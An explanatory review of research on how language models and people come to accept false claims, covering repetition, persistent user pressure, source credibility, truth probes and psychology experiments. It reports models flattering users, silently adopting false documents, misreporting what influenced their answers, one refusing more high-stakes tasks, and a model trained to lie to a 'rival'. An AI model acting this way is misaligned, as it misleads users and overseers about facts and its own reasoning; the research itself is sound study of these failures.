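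The order of the documents mattered a little. With one document on each side, all the models were more likely to keep their original answer if the document supporting it came first. For Llama, the difference was 3.5%, which is much smaller than the effects of repetition.

Asking a model what influenced it doesn't seem to be a good way to detect the problem. Naphade asked Llama which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each one in turn to check. Llama was right on 26% of questions, compared with roughly 11% for guessing among nine documents. Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed their answers, but they were asked only after they had answered, so this is little evidence about whether reasoning first would help.

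### Does a familiar claim seem truer?

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants, each a separate run of GPT-3. The participants first rated a set of statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness. They then rated 32 statements, half of them new.

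The extra scales are included because familiarity can make people respond more favourably in general, which is known as the mere exposure effect. If people also rate a repeated statement as more interesting, important and cheerful, its higher truth rating may be part of that general rise, but if only the truth rating goes up, repetition is affecting judgements of truth specifically.

Griffin and colleagues described the change with a simple formula:

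$$r'=r+\text{offset}+\text{tilt}\times(r-3.5)$$

Here *r* is a statement's average rating when it is new, *r′* is its average rating after an earlier exposure, and 3.5 is the midpoint of the six-point scale. The offset is the change in rating for a statement that starts at 3.5, and the tilt shows whether low-rated statements gain more than high-rated ones.

For truth, the offset was 0.54 in GPT-3 and 0.26 in people, and the tilt was slightly negative in both. When repeated, a statement that GPT-3 rated 2 when new would rise to about 2.8, and one it rated 5 would rise to about 5.3. Neither GPT-3 nor people showed a reliable offset on the other three scales, so repetition seemed to affect truth ratings specifically.

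The effect disappeared in both groups when participants had rated the same statement for truth the first time. This result is less informative for GPT-3 because the second prompt included its earlier rating, so it could repeat that number.

Newer models don't all behave like GPT-3. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) used the same 100 statements in simulated social media feeds. Each model played a user who scrolled through five feeds of four posts and could comment, share or do nothing. One statement appeared in every feed and the others appeared once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the repeated statements scored than the new ones.

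| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues interpret these as four different patterns. Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. Qwen shows a mere exposure effect, because all its ratings rose and importance rose most. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change significantly, and the researchers describe its lower ratings for interest and cheerfulness as mild scepticism. Boredom might be a better comparison, since scepticism should also have lowered its truth ratings.

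Repetition raised the truth ratings of both Gemma and Qwen by about a point on a seven-point scale, regardless of how it affected their other ratings. The distinction between the two models helps explain the effect, but it matters less to someone relying on their answers.

Part of the effect may have come from models matching their ratings to their own earlier responses, because a model that shared a post or commented on it approvingly still had that response in its context when it rated the statement. The study also compared statements the model had seen five times with statements it had never seen, so the results can't show whether five appearances had more effect than one. Differences in the other posts in the feed accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as differences between the statements themselves. Repetition, the choice of model and the choice of scale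 together accounted for about 6%.

### When a user insists

In *The Earth is Flat because…*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of persuasion over several turns. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and had a simulated user state a wrong answer. For up to three more turns, the user either repeated the claim or added a new passage that appealed to logic, credentials or emotion. After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again but left this check out of the conversation history. They stopped once the model gave the wrong answer.

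On average across the different approaches, GPT-4 ended up wrong on 20.7% of the questions and Llama 2 7B on 78.2%. When the user only repeated the claim, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed between 1.4 and 2 times as many answers after four turns as after one, so at least half of the changes happened in the first turn. Xu and colleagues call GPT-4 "nearly immune" to repetition, even though the number of answers it changed doubled over the four turns on one set of questions.

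These ratios overstate the effect of repetition, because the total can only go up. If a model had a steady 10% chance of failing each check, its total would rise from 10% to 34% over four turns, even though the fourth statement was no more persuasive than the first. The totals for ChatGPT and GPT-4 grew more slowly, which suggests that answers that survived the first statement were harder to change. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had repeated the question without any false claim.

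New arguments worked better than simply repeating the claim. Across the 20 pairings of five models with four sets of questions, logical passages were the most effective approach in 15 and appeals to credentials in the other 5.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of a user's persistence from the effect of the answer the user suggests. Asking small open-weight models a question again, or agreeing with them, corrected almost none of their wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers after the question was repeated once. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, while telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Suggesting a plausible wrong answer also turned many correct answers into errors. Telling a model only that it was wrong made its answers less stable but didn't push them in any particular direction.

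Repeating a suggested answer may still make a model more likely to accept it. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with a user's wrong opinion more often when the user stated it over several rounds than when they stated it once. When the user objected without suggesting another answer, the models gave in at very different rates, 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B, 10.7% for Mistral-7B and 38.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

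*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which ten models changed 46% of their answers on average when asked "are you sure?" It also notes that benchmarks differ in the number of turns, the type of objection and whether the user suggests an answer. A higher rate in one benchmark than in another may reflect any of these differences.

The best current models usually withstand a single objection. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct solutions to engineering problems about forces in structures, and a message from a student insisting that the work was wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the correct work 96.5% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%. On problems they could solve themselves, commercial models wrongly rejected the solution 12.4% of the time overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake most often (25.5%) and Gemini 4 Argon least often (1.6%).

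A false claim may be more persuasive after the model has given its own answer. In the medical experiment by Ping and colleagues, models accepted false claims nearly three times as often overall when the claim challenged a correct answer as when it came with the question. This is surprising, because a model that has just answered correctly should be harder to mislead. The user stated the claim only once in both cases, so the difference comes from timing, not repetition. However, GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim slightly less often when it came after the answer, and an earlier study using the same collection of medical questions found the opposite pattern overall.

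After a challenge, two of the models gave in less than 2% of the time when they used little of their written reasoning to re-examine their own answer, and about 77% of the time when they used more than 40% of it this way. This re-examination may have led them to give in, or they may have written more about their earlier answer because they were already abandoning it.

Real users often change their arguments as they go, which makes it harder to tell insistence from evidence. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores how models respond to each separately. For example, a manager might ask a model to agree that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model fails if it agrees because the manager keeps insisting, but it also fails if it refuses to change its view after seeing a verified message in which the colleague admits it. In conversations with five user messages, the eight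 models tested tended either to give in under sustained pressure or, if told to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive. The failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, whenever they could, kept one that another model had failed.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026), a simulated user pressed models for 20 turns to accept false claims, such as that the Earth is flat or that 2 + 2 = 5, without offering evidence. Eight models available in October 2025 all gave in, typically after three to eight turns. Some of their successors from February 2026 resisted appeals to friendship and trust that had worked before, but eventually gave in to philosophical arguments, such as the argument that a model can't verify anything it learned in training.

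This shows that models could give in, but not how often they did. The researchers ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure at a given turn if the model gave in during any of the five runs. A model with just a 1% chance of giving in at each turn, independently, would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in the 100 turns across those runs. Refusing to take a position also counted as giving in, so some failures may have been doubts about the Earth's shape rather than agreement that it is flat. The user also tried a different tactic at every turn, so a model that gave in late may have done so because it met an argument it couldn't answer, rather than because the claim was repeated.

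## Does the model know the claim is false when it goes along with it?

A model that learned a 5 pm closing time in training may answer 6 pm after reading a web page because the page's time replaced the trained one without any internal sign of a contradiction. Or the model may have registered the contradiction and followed the page anyway, with or without telling the user.

The right fix depends on whether the model detects a conflict between the claim and its own knowledge. A model that doesn't detect the conflict has nothing to disclose and needs to get better at checking claims. If it detects the conflict but doesn't mention it, developers could train it to do so, or build a monitor that looks for signs of the conflict inside the model. Researchers have looked for such signs in models' replies, in the reasoning they write before replying, and in their internal activity.

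### What models tell the user

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* tested whether models say so when a document contradicts what they have learned. It used its 86 exam questions, which the five models could all reliably answer unaided. The false documents defending the wrong answers were written at three levels of formality, as a casual social media post, an encyclopedia entry or something like a scientific article. In the first test, the models read the encyclopedia version, chose an answer and justified it in two to four sentences. Another model then judged whether they had pointed out the contradiction.

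Across these questions and two older sets of false passages, only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. The models gave the fewest warnings about the psychology documents, which also misled them most.

In silent adoption, a model follows the false document without mentioning a conflict. In flagged adoption, it mentions the conflict but follows the document anyway. Silent adoption was more common, and flagged adoption was most visible in Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B. All five models kept the right answer much more often when they flagged the conflict. Part of this link is almost automatic, because a model that rejects a document has to explain why, while a model that follows it can just cite it. Making models flag more conflicts therefore might not make them harder to mislead.

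The researchers describe silent adoption as a failure to register the conflict, but a reply that doesn't mention the conflict is poor evidence that the model missed it. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their written reasoning than in their replies, and chat products often hide that reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it more often in its replies, so the written reasoning isn't a complete record either.

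A second test put the false documents into realistic requests, some with low stakes, such as updating personal notes, and others with high stakes, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim. Sonnet 5 refused more high-stakes tasks than the other models, but was less likely to flag the problem when it did the work. Higher stakes didn't make the models flag more conflicts overall, but lower plausibility did. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents and only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

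Models also do badly when the prompt asks them to disclose what influenced them. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models end each answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on. To check these lines, they asked each question four more times without the user's suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but at most once in the four tries without it.

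When a suggestion influenced the answer, nine of the eleven models named it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% and GPT-5.5 in 55%. But when a suggestion made no difference, these two models still credited it in 65% and 23% of cases, respectively. GPT-5.5 had the highest average accuracy across the two kinds of suggestion, at 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These omissions don't show that the models were hiding anything. To name an influence correctly, a model needs some idea of what it would have answered otherwise, and it may not have one. But another result shows that a model can have this information and still not give it to the user. When the researchers trained a model to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, its reasoning scored 74%, but its final line stayed at 50%.

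### Checking a claim and helping with a task

A model may recognise a falsehood when someone asks about it and still leave it alone while doing something else. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measured this gap with 537 false statements, each in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received each statement in three kinds of request:

- a direct question about whether the statement was true;
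- a student's request for search terms or study resources on the topic;
- a professor's request for academic papers on it.

Most of the models pushed back less often when helping the student or professor than when verifying the statement. The two Qwen 3.5 models had the smallest gaps. Models also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend.

The gap shows that models can identify some of the falsehoods they leave uncorrected, but it doesn't show that they notice them while replying. As with a presupposed claim, the request may not lead the model to check the statement. One of the study's experiments supports this explanation. When the researchers made replies begin with "Wait a minute", the models pushed back more, and in English some did so as often as when asked directly to verify the statement. The phrase contains no information about the statement,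 so the models must already have had what they needed to object. It also made them object to some true statements.

Even when a reply contains a correction, the user may miss it. In the student and professor requests, 65.3% of replies contained some pushback, but 29.4% of all replies mixed it with praise or confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies. The praise or confirmation usually came first, so a model might call a false idea insightful before describing it as an oversimplification.

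The researchers tested how this affects readers by showing model replies to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated each false statement's accuracy before and after reading. Participants also had to list search terms from the reply so that, like real students, they would be reading for something other than a correction. Among English and German speakers, only a plain refutation with no affirmation reliably lowered the accuracy ratings. Even then, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time after reading, and German speakers only 43.8%. With indirect pushback, the figure was about 29% in both groups.

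By contrast, the Chinese speakers changed their ratings significantly only after replies that affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly. The reason is unclear because the three groups differed in education as well as language. Length probably made corrections easier to miss in every group, since replies to these kinds of request averaged about 47 lines and only two or three of those lines contained any pushback.

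### Source and user directions

A model's text doesn't always show what happens inside it, so some researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each word. At each layer, these numbers define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers call the difference between the average points for two kinds of prompt a direction.

Kumar and Chopra calculated a source direction by taking the average activations for prompts in which a "verified source" gave a wrong answer and subtracting the average for neutral prompts. They calculated a user direction in the same way from prompts in which a self-described expert user gave the wrong answer. They then removed each direction as the model worked, using the formula

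$$h'=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v̂* is the direction scaled to length 1, and *h* · *v̂* measures how far *h* extends along that direction. With α = 1, the formula completely removes the part of *h* along *v̂* and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v̂* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

The table shows how much each removal changed the share of wrong answers that the models accepted, in percentage points.

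| Model | Direction removed | Change when a source gave the wrong answer | Change when a user gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In all three models, removing a direction affected the kind of claim it came from more than the other kind. The difference was clearest in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did.

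Two other models don't show the separation. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to sources by 70.1 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did, so Kumar and Chopra leave that model out of their conclusion. Gemma-4 often followed false sources, but they found no direction that reliably controlled whether it did.

The source and user directions are also nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 would mean identical directions). Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents the fact that someone has endorsed an answer, and that a small remainder represents who endorsed it. They tested the remainder by shifting activations from the source pattern towards the user pattern without changing the prompt. This removed 55% to 61% of the difference between how far the models followed the source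 and how far they followed the user.

Shapira and colleagues found evidence that deferring to users and accepting reliable corrections partly depend on the same weights. They identified a tiny set of weights that supported deference to users in open models and set them to zero. The models then deferred less, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Kumar and Chopra didn't check whether their models could still use correct sources after a removal, so their method may have the same side effect.

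None of this shows that a model believed the false claim or knew it was false. The directions track who endorsed an answer, not whether the answer is true. If removing the source direction brings back the right answer, the model could still produce that answer, but it may not have registered any conflict when it went along with the false claim. Similarly, a person who copies the wrong time, 6 pm, from a poster may remember the right time, 5 pm, only when someone asks.

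### Is there an internal signal of error?

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) presents evidence that models register falsehoods and go along with them anyway. Pandey ranked the attention heads in twelve open-weight models by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then ranked them again using their responses to users with right and wrong opinions. Depending on the model, between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings, whereas chance would produce an overlap of about one head.

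Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model's agreement with false opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging separate statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, and that models agree with users despite that signal.

The experiment shows that the heads help the model resist false opinions, but it is weaker evidence about cases where the model agrees with them. The rankings came from averages over many prompts, and Gemma normally agreed with only 28% of false opinions, so the signal may be strong when the model resists and weak or absent when it doesn't. The unchanged accuracy also fits poorly with Pandey's account, because a model that lost its error signal should judge statements less accurately, unless it has another way to judge them.

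*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* looked only at questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after a user suggested the wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the suggestion began to influence the outcome around layer 12, before the model retrieved any answer. No answer stood out until about layer 17, when the user's wrong answer rose sharply. The heads that normally retrieve the right answer retrieved the user's instead. On this account, the suggestion redirects retrieval before the model finds the right answer, so the model isn't suppressing an answer it has already found.

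When the user only asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, a separate set of heads suppressed the model's original answer and promoted another. Whether the right answer is active when a model gives in may therefore depend on whether the model has already stated it.

The two studies may be compatible, since a model could detect that something is wrong with 6 pm without retrieving 5 pm. But both are about users' opinions, and a document might have a different effect.

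*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* comes closer to that case because it puts false facts in a system prompt. The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words that activity points towards, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. In an ordinary Qwen3-8B model, a false fact raised this measure well above its level with no fact present. When the model went along with the false fact, it nearly always named the prompt as the source.

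The version trained to believe tagged facts acted on new false facts much more readily, and its internal reading for words about falsity fell to about the level for true facts. A model can therefore act on a false claim with or without an internal sign of error. But the ordinary model usually didn't treat the false fact as true, so its reading was taken while it processed text the trained version had written. That reading shows that the ordinary model marks false text as false, but not that it does so while agreeing with the text.

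### How context changes what a model represents as true

Context can also change a model's truth direction, the internal pattern that separates true statements from false ones. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) calculated this direction for each statement with and without an accompanying passage, in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and measured the angle between the two. Passages that contradicted the models' knowledge turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. In three of the models, the angle kept growing in the later layers. The contradicting passages were also longer, averaging 82 words compared with 51, which may explain some of the difference.

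A larger angle doesn't show which answer the model now represents as true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this in Gemma 3 27B with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Theirs gave each answer a score φ for how factual it appeared. For a set of questions *q*, each with a true answer *a*⁺ and a false answer *a*⁻, they calculated

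$$\text{margin}=\sum_q\left[\varphi(q,a^+)-\varphi(q,a^-)\right]$$

A positive margin means that the true answers look more factual overall, and a negative one means that the false answers do.

In one conversation, the assistant began by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The researchers presented these replies to Gemma as its own, though it hadn't written them. The margin for questions about chakras became negative, and the model's accuracy on them fell from 77.8% to 0%. On general science questions, the margin stayed roughly the same and accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%. A similar reversal followed a conversation about whether the model was conscious, although the right answers there are more open to dispute.

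Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adopting a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed. When a script had two models argue for and against their own consciousness, the representations switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories, even one about a language model becoming conscious, had much less effect. If this explanation is right, a false claim may have more effect when the model has endorsed it in earlier replies than when it appears in a document. However, the researchers tested only a few conversations and didn't establish that the representations caused the answers.

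Role-play doesn't always have this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. When a system prompt described the character, the model adopted the identity in every test. But a truth probe still mostly classified claims the character would have believed as false, such as the claim that an invisible "aether" carries light. One possible reason these results differ from those of Lampinen and colleagues is that the prompts described the character but didn't lead the model through a conversation endorsing each claim.

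A reversed probe also doesn't prove that a model has lost track of the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a Gemma-2-9B model to report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted only to conversations with allies almost always ranked the true number as false in conversations with rivals, scoring 0.006, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

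The first probe failed because, with allies, the true number and the number the model was supposed to report were always the same, so the probe could have learned to detect either. With rivals the two were opposites, so a score of 0.006 for detecting the truth is also a score of 0.994 for detecting the required answer. The prompt stated the secret number, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of it rather than a judgement about what was true.

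Lampinen and colleagues tried to avoid this confusion by also fitting their probe to conversations where the user asked for the opposite of every real answer. This makes it less likely that the probe only tracked the expected reply, but a conversation about chakras differs from an explicit request for opposites. A model could still hold the right answer in a form the probe missed.

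## Are models misled by the same things as people?

Researchers often describe models' mistakes in terms borrowed from psychology, such as authority bias and the illusory truth effect. People and models make some of the same mistakes. Both are more likely to accept a claim they have encountered before, or one from an impressive source.

People and models could still make the same mistake for different reasons. A person may believe that a museum closes at 6 pm because the time feels familiar and they have forgotten that it came from an unreliable website. A model that gives the same answer usually still has the website's name in its context, so a remedy that helps the person remember the source would not help the model.

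### Repetition

*Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) reports one of the first experiments on repetition and belief. Students rated how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. The statements were plausible, but few students would have known whether they were true. One false statement, according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Ratings rose for the statements that were repeated in every session, whether they were true or false, and didn't change for the others.

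In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies of the illusory truth effect. People rated repeated statements truer than new ones by about 0.53 standard deviations, and truer than they had rated the same statements the first time by 0.39. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, an average repeated statement would then be rated truer than about 64% of new ones. The effect is small, but it appears in both five-year-old children and eighty-year-old adults.

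Models are less uniform, since repetition raised truth ratings in only some of those that Bouleimen and colleagues tested.

What people do when they first see a statement makes a large difference. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.42 when people had first done an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement was, and only 0.10 when they had first judged whether it was true. GPT-3 showed the same pattern, although it could copy its earlier rating from the prompt.

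Telling people that a particular statement was false, or that its source was unreliable, reversed the effect of repetition on average, so they rated the repeated statement as slightly less true than a new one. A general warning that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. Models also seem hard to protect this way, since telling them to disregard repetition only partly worked in Schuster and colleagues' experiment.

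Rewording a statement doesn't remove the effect of repetition in people either. The effect size was 0.63 for reworded statements and 0.36 for exact repeats, but only 16 of the 366 results involved rewording and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) found that trivia statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them, up to 27 times.

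### Does knowledge protect people?

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition makes people more likely to accept a false claim even if they know the right answer. For example, people who knew that the Pacific is larger were still more likely to accept the claim "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" after it was repeated. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition affects belief only when people don't know the answer.

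The researchers compared two accounts of how people decide. Both involve fluency, which is how easily someone processes a piece of information. In the fluency-first account, people search their memory only if the statement doesn't already feel true. In the knowledge-first account, they go by the feeling only if their memory gives no answer. Let *K* be the chance that someone recalls the relevant fact, *F* the chance that they rely on fluency, and *G* the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. The chance that they call a false statement true is then

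$$P_{\text{fluency first}}=F+(1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

$$P_{\text{knowledge first}}=(1-K)\,[F+(1-F)\,G]$$

Suppose that *K* is 80%, *G* is 50%, and repetition raises *F* from 10% to 20%. In the fluency-first account, acceptance of the false statement rises from 19% to 28%. In the knowledge-first account, it rises only from 11% to 12%. Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the fluency-first account better.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this conclusion. In the original knowledge-first model, different combinations of *F* and *G* gave identical predictions. The researchers fixed this flaw and also allowed for the possibility that people recall knowledge less easily when a statement is false. The two accounts then performed about equally well on seven existing datasets.

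The researchers next had 198 people judge 120 statements, a third of them absurd. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 standard deviations on true statements, 0.25 on plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on absurd ones, and only the knowledge-first account fitted these results. A second experiment, with 126 students, gave less clear results. Before some statements, the students read a helpful fact, such as that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Reading these facts made them much more accurate but didn't change the size of the repetition effect. The knowledge-first account again fitted better than its rival, but it didn't fit well.

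Repetition may appear to have less effect on belief in absurd claims even if people are no better at resisting them. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) argue in *Repetition Increases Perceived Truth Equally for Plausible and Implausible Statements* that the way researchers measure belief can produce this pattern by itself. If nearly everyone firmly rejects a statement, repetition can make it seem slightly truer without changing many answers. The same problem affects flip rates in models, which measure how often a model changes its answer.

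The evidence on absurd claims is also mixed. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) describes the effect as reliable even for highly implausible statements, but Ye and colleagues cite studies in which it wasn't. Strong opinions don't seem to prevent the effect, since *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports it in people who accept climate science.

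People and models look more different when they receive one contrary claim. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had people estimate the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimate, and let them revise their own. Researchers measure how far people move with the weight of advice:

$$w=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

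Someone who thinks the museum closes at 5 pm, hears 6 pm and settles on 5:20 has given the advice a weight of one third. People usually gave more weight to their own estimate than to the advice. One explanation is that they know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's.

By contrast, the models that Jeripity Venkata tested usually followed a single false sentence. But the tasks differed, because Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants had just committed to an estimate and knew that the researchers wanted their own opinion. The models had not committed to an answer and may have taken the sentence as a premise.

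### Sources

The classic experiment on sources is Hovland and Weiss (1951), *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave history students at Yale a booklet of four articles on current controversies, with the source named at the end of each. Some students saw an article attributed to a source that most students trusted, while others saw the same article attributed to one that most distrusted. For example, 94% of the students rated J. Robert Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

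The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what they thought was an unrelated survey. The table shows the share of cases in which a student's opinion moved towards the article's conclusion, minus the share in which it moved away.

| Question | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Should shops sell antihistamines without a prescription? | 22.6% (medical journal) | 13.3% (popular picture magazine) |
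| Can anyone build a practical atomic submarine yet? | 36.0% (Oppenheimer) | 0.0% (*Pravda*) |
| Is the steel industry to blame for the steel shortage? | 22.9% (planning board's bulletin) | −3.8% (anti-labour columnist) |
| Will television reduce the number of cinemas? | 12.9% (*Fortune*) | 16.7% (film gossip columnist) |
| All four | 23.0% | 6.6% |

The students learned the facts in the articles equally well from trusted and distrusted sources, getting about 3.3 out of 4 questions right. Hovland and Weiss therefore think that a distrusted source interferes with acceptance but not with learning, as if the reader were thinking, "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it." The source also affected how students judged the argument. Of those who already agreed with an article and saw a trusted source, 72% thought that its facts justified its conclusion, compared with 37% of those who hadn't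 agreed and saw a distrusted source.

Four weeks later, the difference had gone. Across both periods, the net shift was about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Psychologists call this delayed rise in the influence of a distrusted source the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggest that people gradually stop connecting the claim with its source, so they lose their reason for rejecting it but still remember some of the content. Of the students who had disagreed with a distrusted source, 93% could name it straight after reading and 55% a month later.

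Only 61 students attended all three sessions, and later researchers have found the sleeper effect hard to reproduce. The immediate advantage of a trusted source is much better established. In *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, Pornpitakpan (2004) reviewed five decades of research and concluded that credible sources are generally more persuasive, with some exceptions. For instance, the source matters less if people learn who it is only after reading the message.

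Hovland and Weiss didn't test the articles without a source, so they couldn't tell whether trusted sources made them more persuasive or distrusted sources made them less so. They suspected it was mostly the distrusted sources. MedMisBench did include claims without a source when testing models, and its results fit that suspicion. Attributing a claim to a patient weakened it far more than citing an authority strengthened it.

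*Dissociation of Processes in Belief* (Begg, Anas and Farinacci, 1992) compared the effects of repetition and source reliability on belief. People heard statements from several speakers and learned which speakers told the truth and which didn't. They later rated statements from the unreliable speakers as truer than new ones, unless the speakers were especially easy to remember. But Ye and colleagues found that, on average, warnings about the source outweighed repetition. Both findings make sense if the outcome depends on whether people remember the warning when they rate the statement.

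Familiarity can even change where people think a claim came from. Nieman Lab's *What makes fake news feel true when it isn't?* (2020), which reprints parts of a book by psychologists, describes an experiment by Fragale and Heath. People read statements, such as one about a cancer risk from the wax in noodle cups, either two or five times, then guessed whether each came from *Consumer Reports*, a respected magazine, or the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. They were more likely to credit *Consumer Reports* with the statements they had read five times.

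Models also favour official sources, which *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares to authority bias in people. The researchers presented false statements, such as "Water itself is highly toxic", as tweets, blog posts, news reports or research papers. ChatGPT and two early open-weight models gave fewer correct answers with each step up in the source's credibility. But the people in this study only graded the answers and didn't take the test. A fake research paper also usually contains more apparent evidence than a fake tweet, so the models may have responded to the evidence rather than the author's status.

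### Details and pictures

Trivial details can make a witness more convincing. Bell and Loftus (1989), in *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom*, had mock jurors read testimony about a crime with or without details that had no bearing on who did it. The details influenced their verdicts, partly because jurors assumed that a witness who remembered small things had paid attention and had a good memory. As with the details on the museum's listings page, that assumption is reasonable unless witnesses can invent details with no effort or risk.

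Details can also lead people to break a basic rule of probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. In one version of the test, about 85% of people chose the second answer, which is wrong because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. An added detail can make a story seem more likely even though it makes the story less probable.

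A photo can make people more likely to believe a claim even when it contains no evidence for it. Nieman Lab's extracts describe experiments in which people saw a celebrity's name, sometimes with an ordinary photo of that person at work, and judged the claim "This person is alive". They accepted the claim more often when there was a photo. The same photos also made other people more likely to accept the claim "This person is dead", though they can't have been evidence for both claims.

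No experiment on models has isolated the effect of detail this cleanly.

### How easily do people believe false news?

Most of these experiments use statements that people can't easily check, which can make people seem very gullible. People do better with news. *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 11,561 Americans from 31 experiments. They correctly judged about 69% of true headlines and 67% of false ones, which gives a discrimination score (*d′*) of about 0.9. Older people and those who scored higher on tests of analytical thinking were better at telling the two apart. People were more inclined to call a headline true if it seemed familiar or suited their politics.

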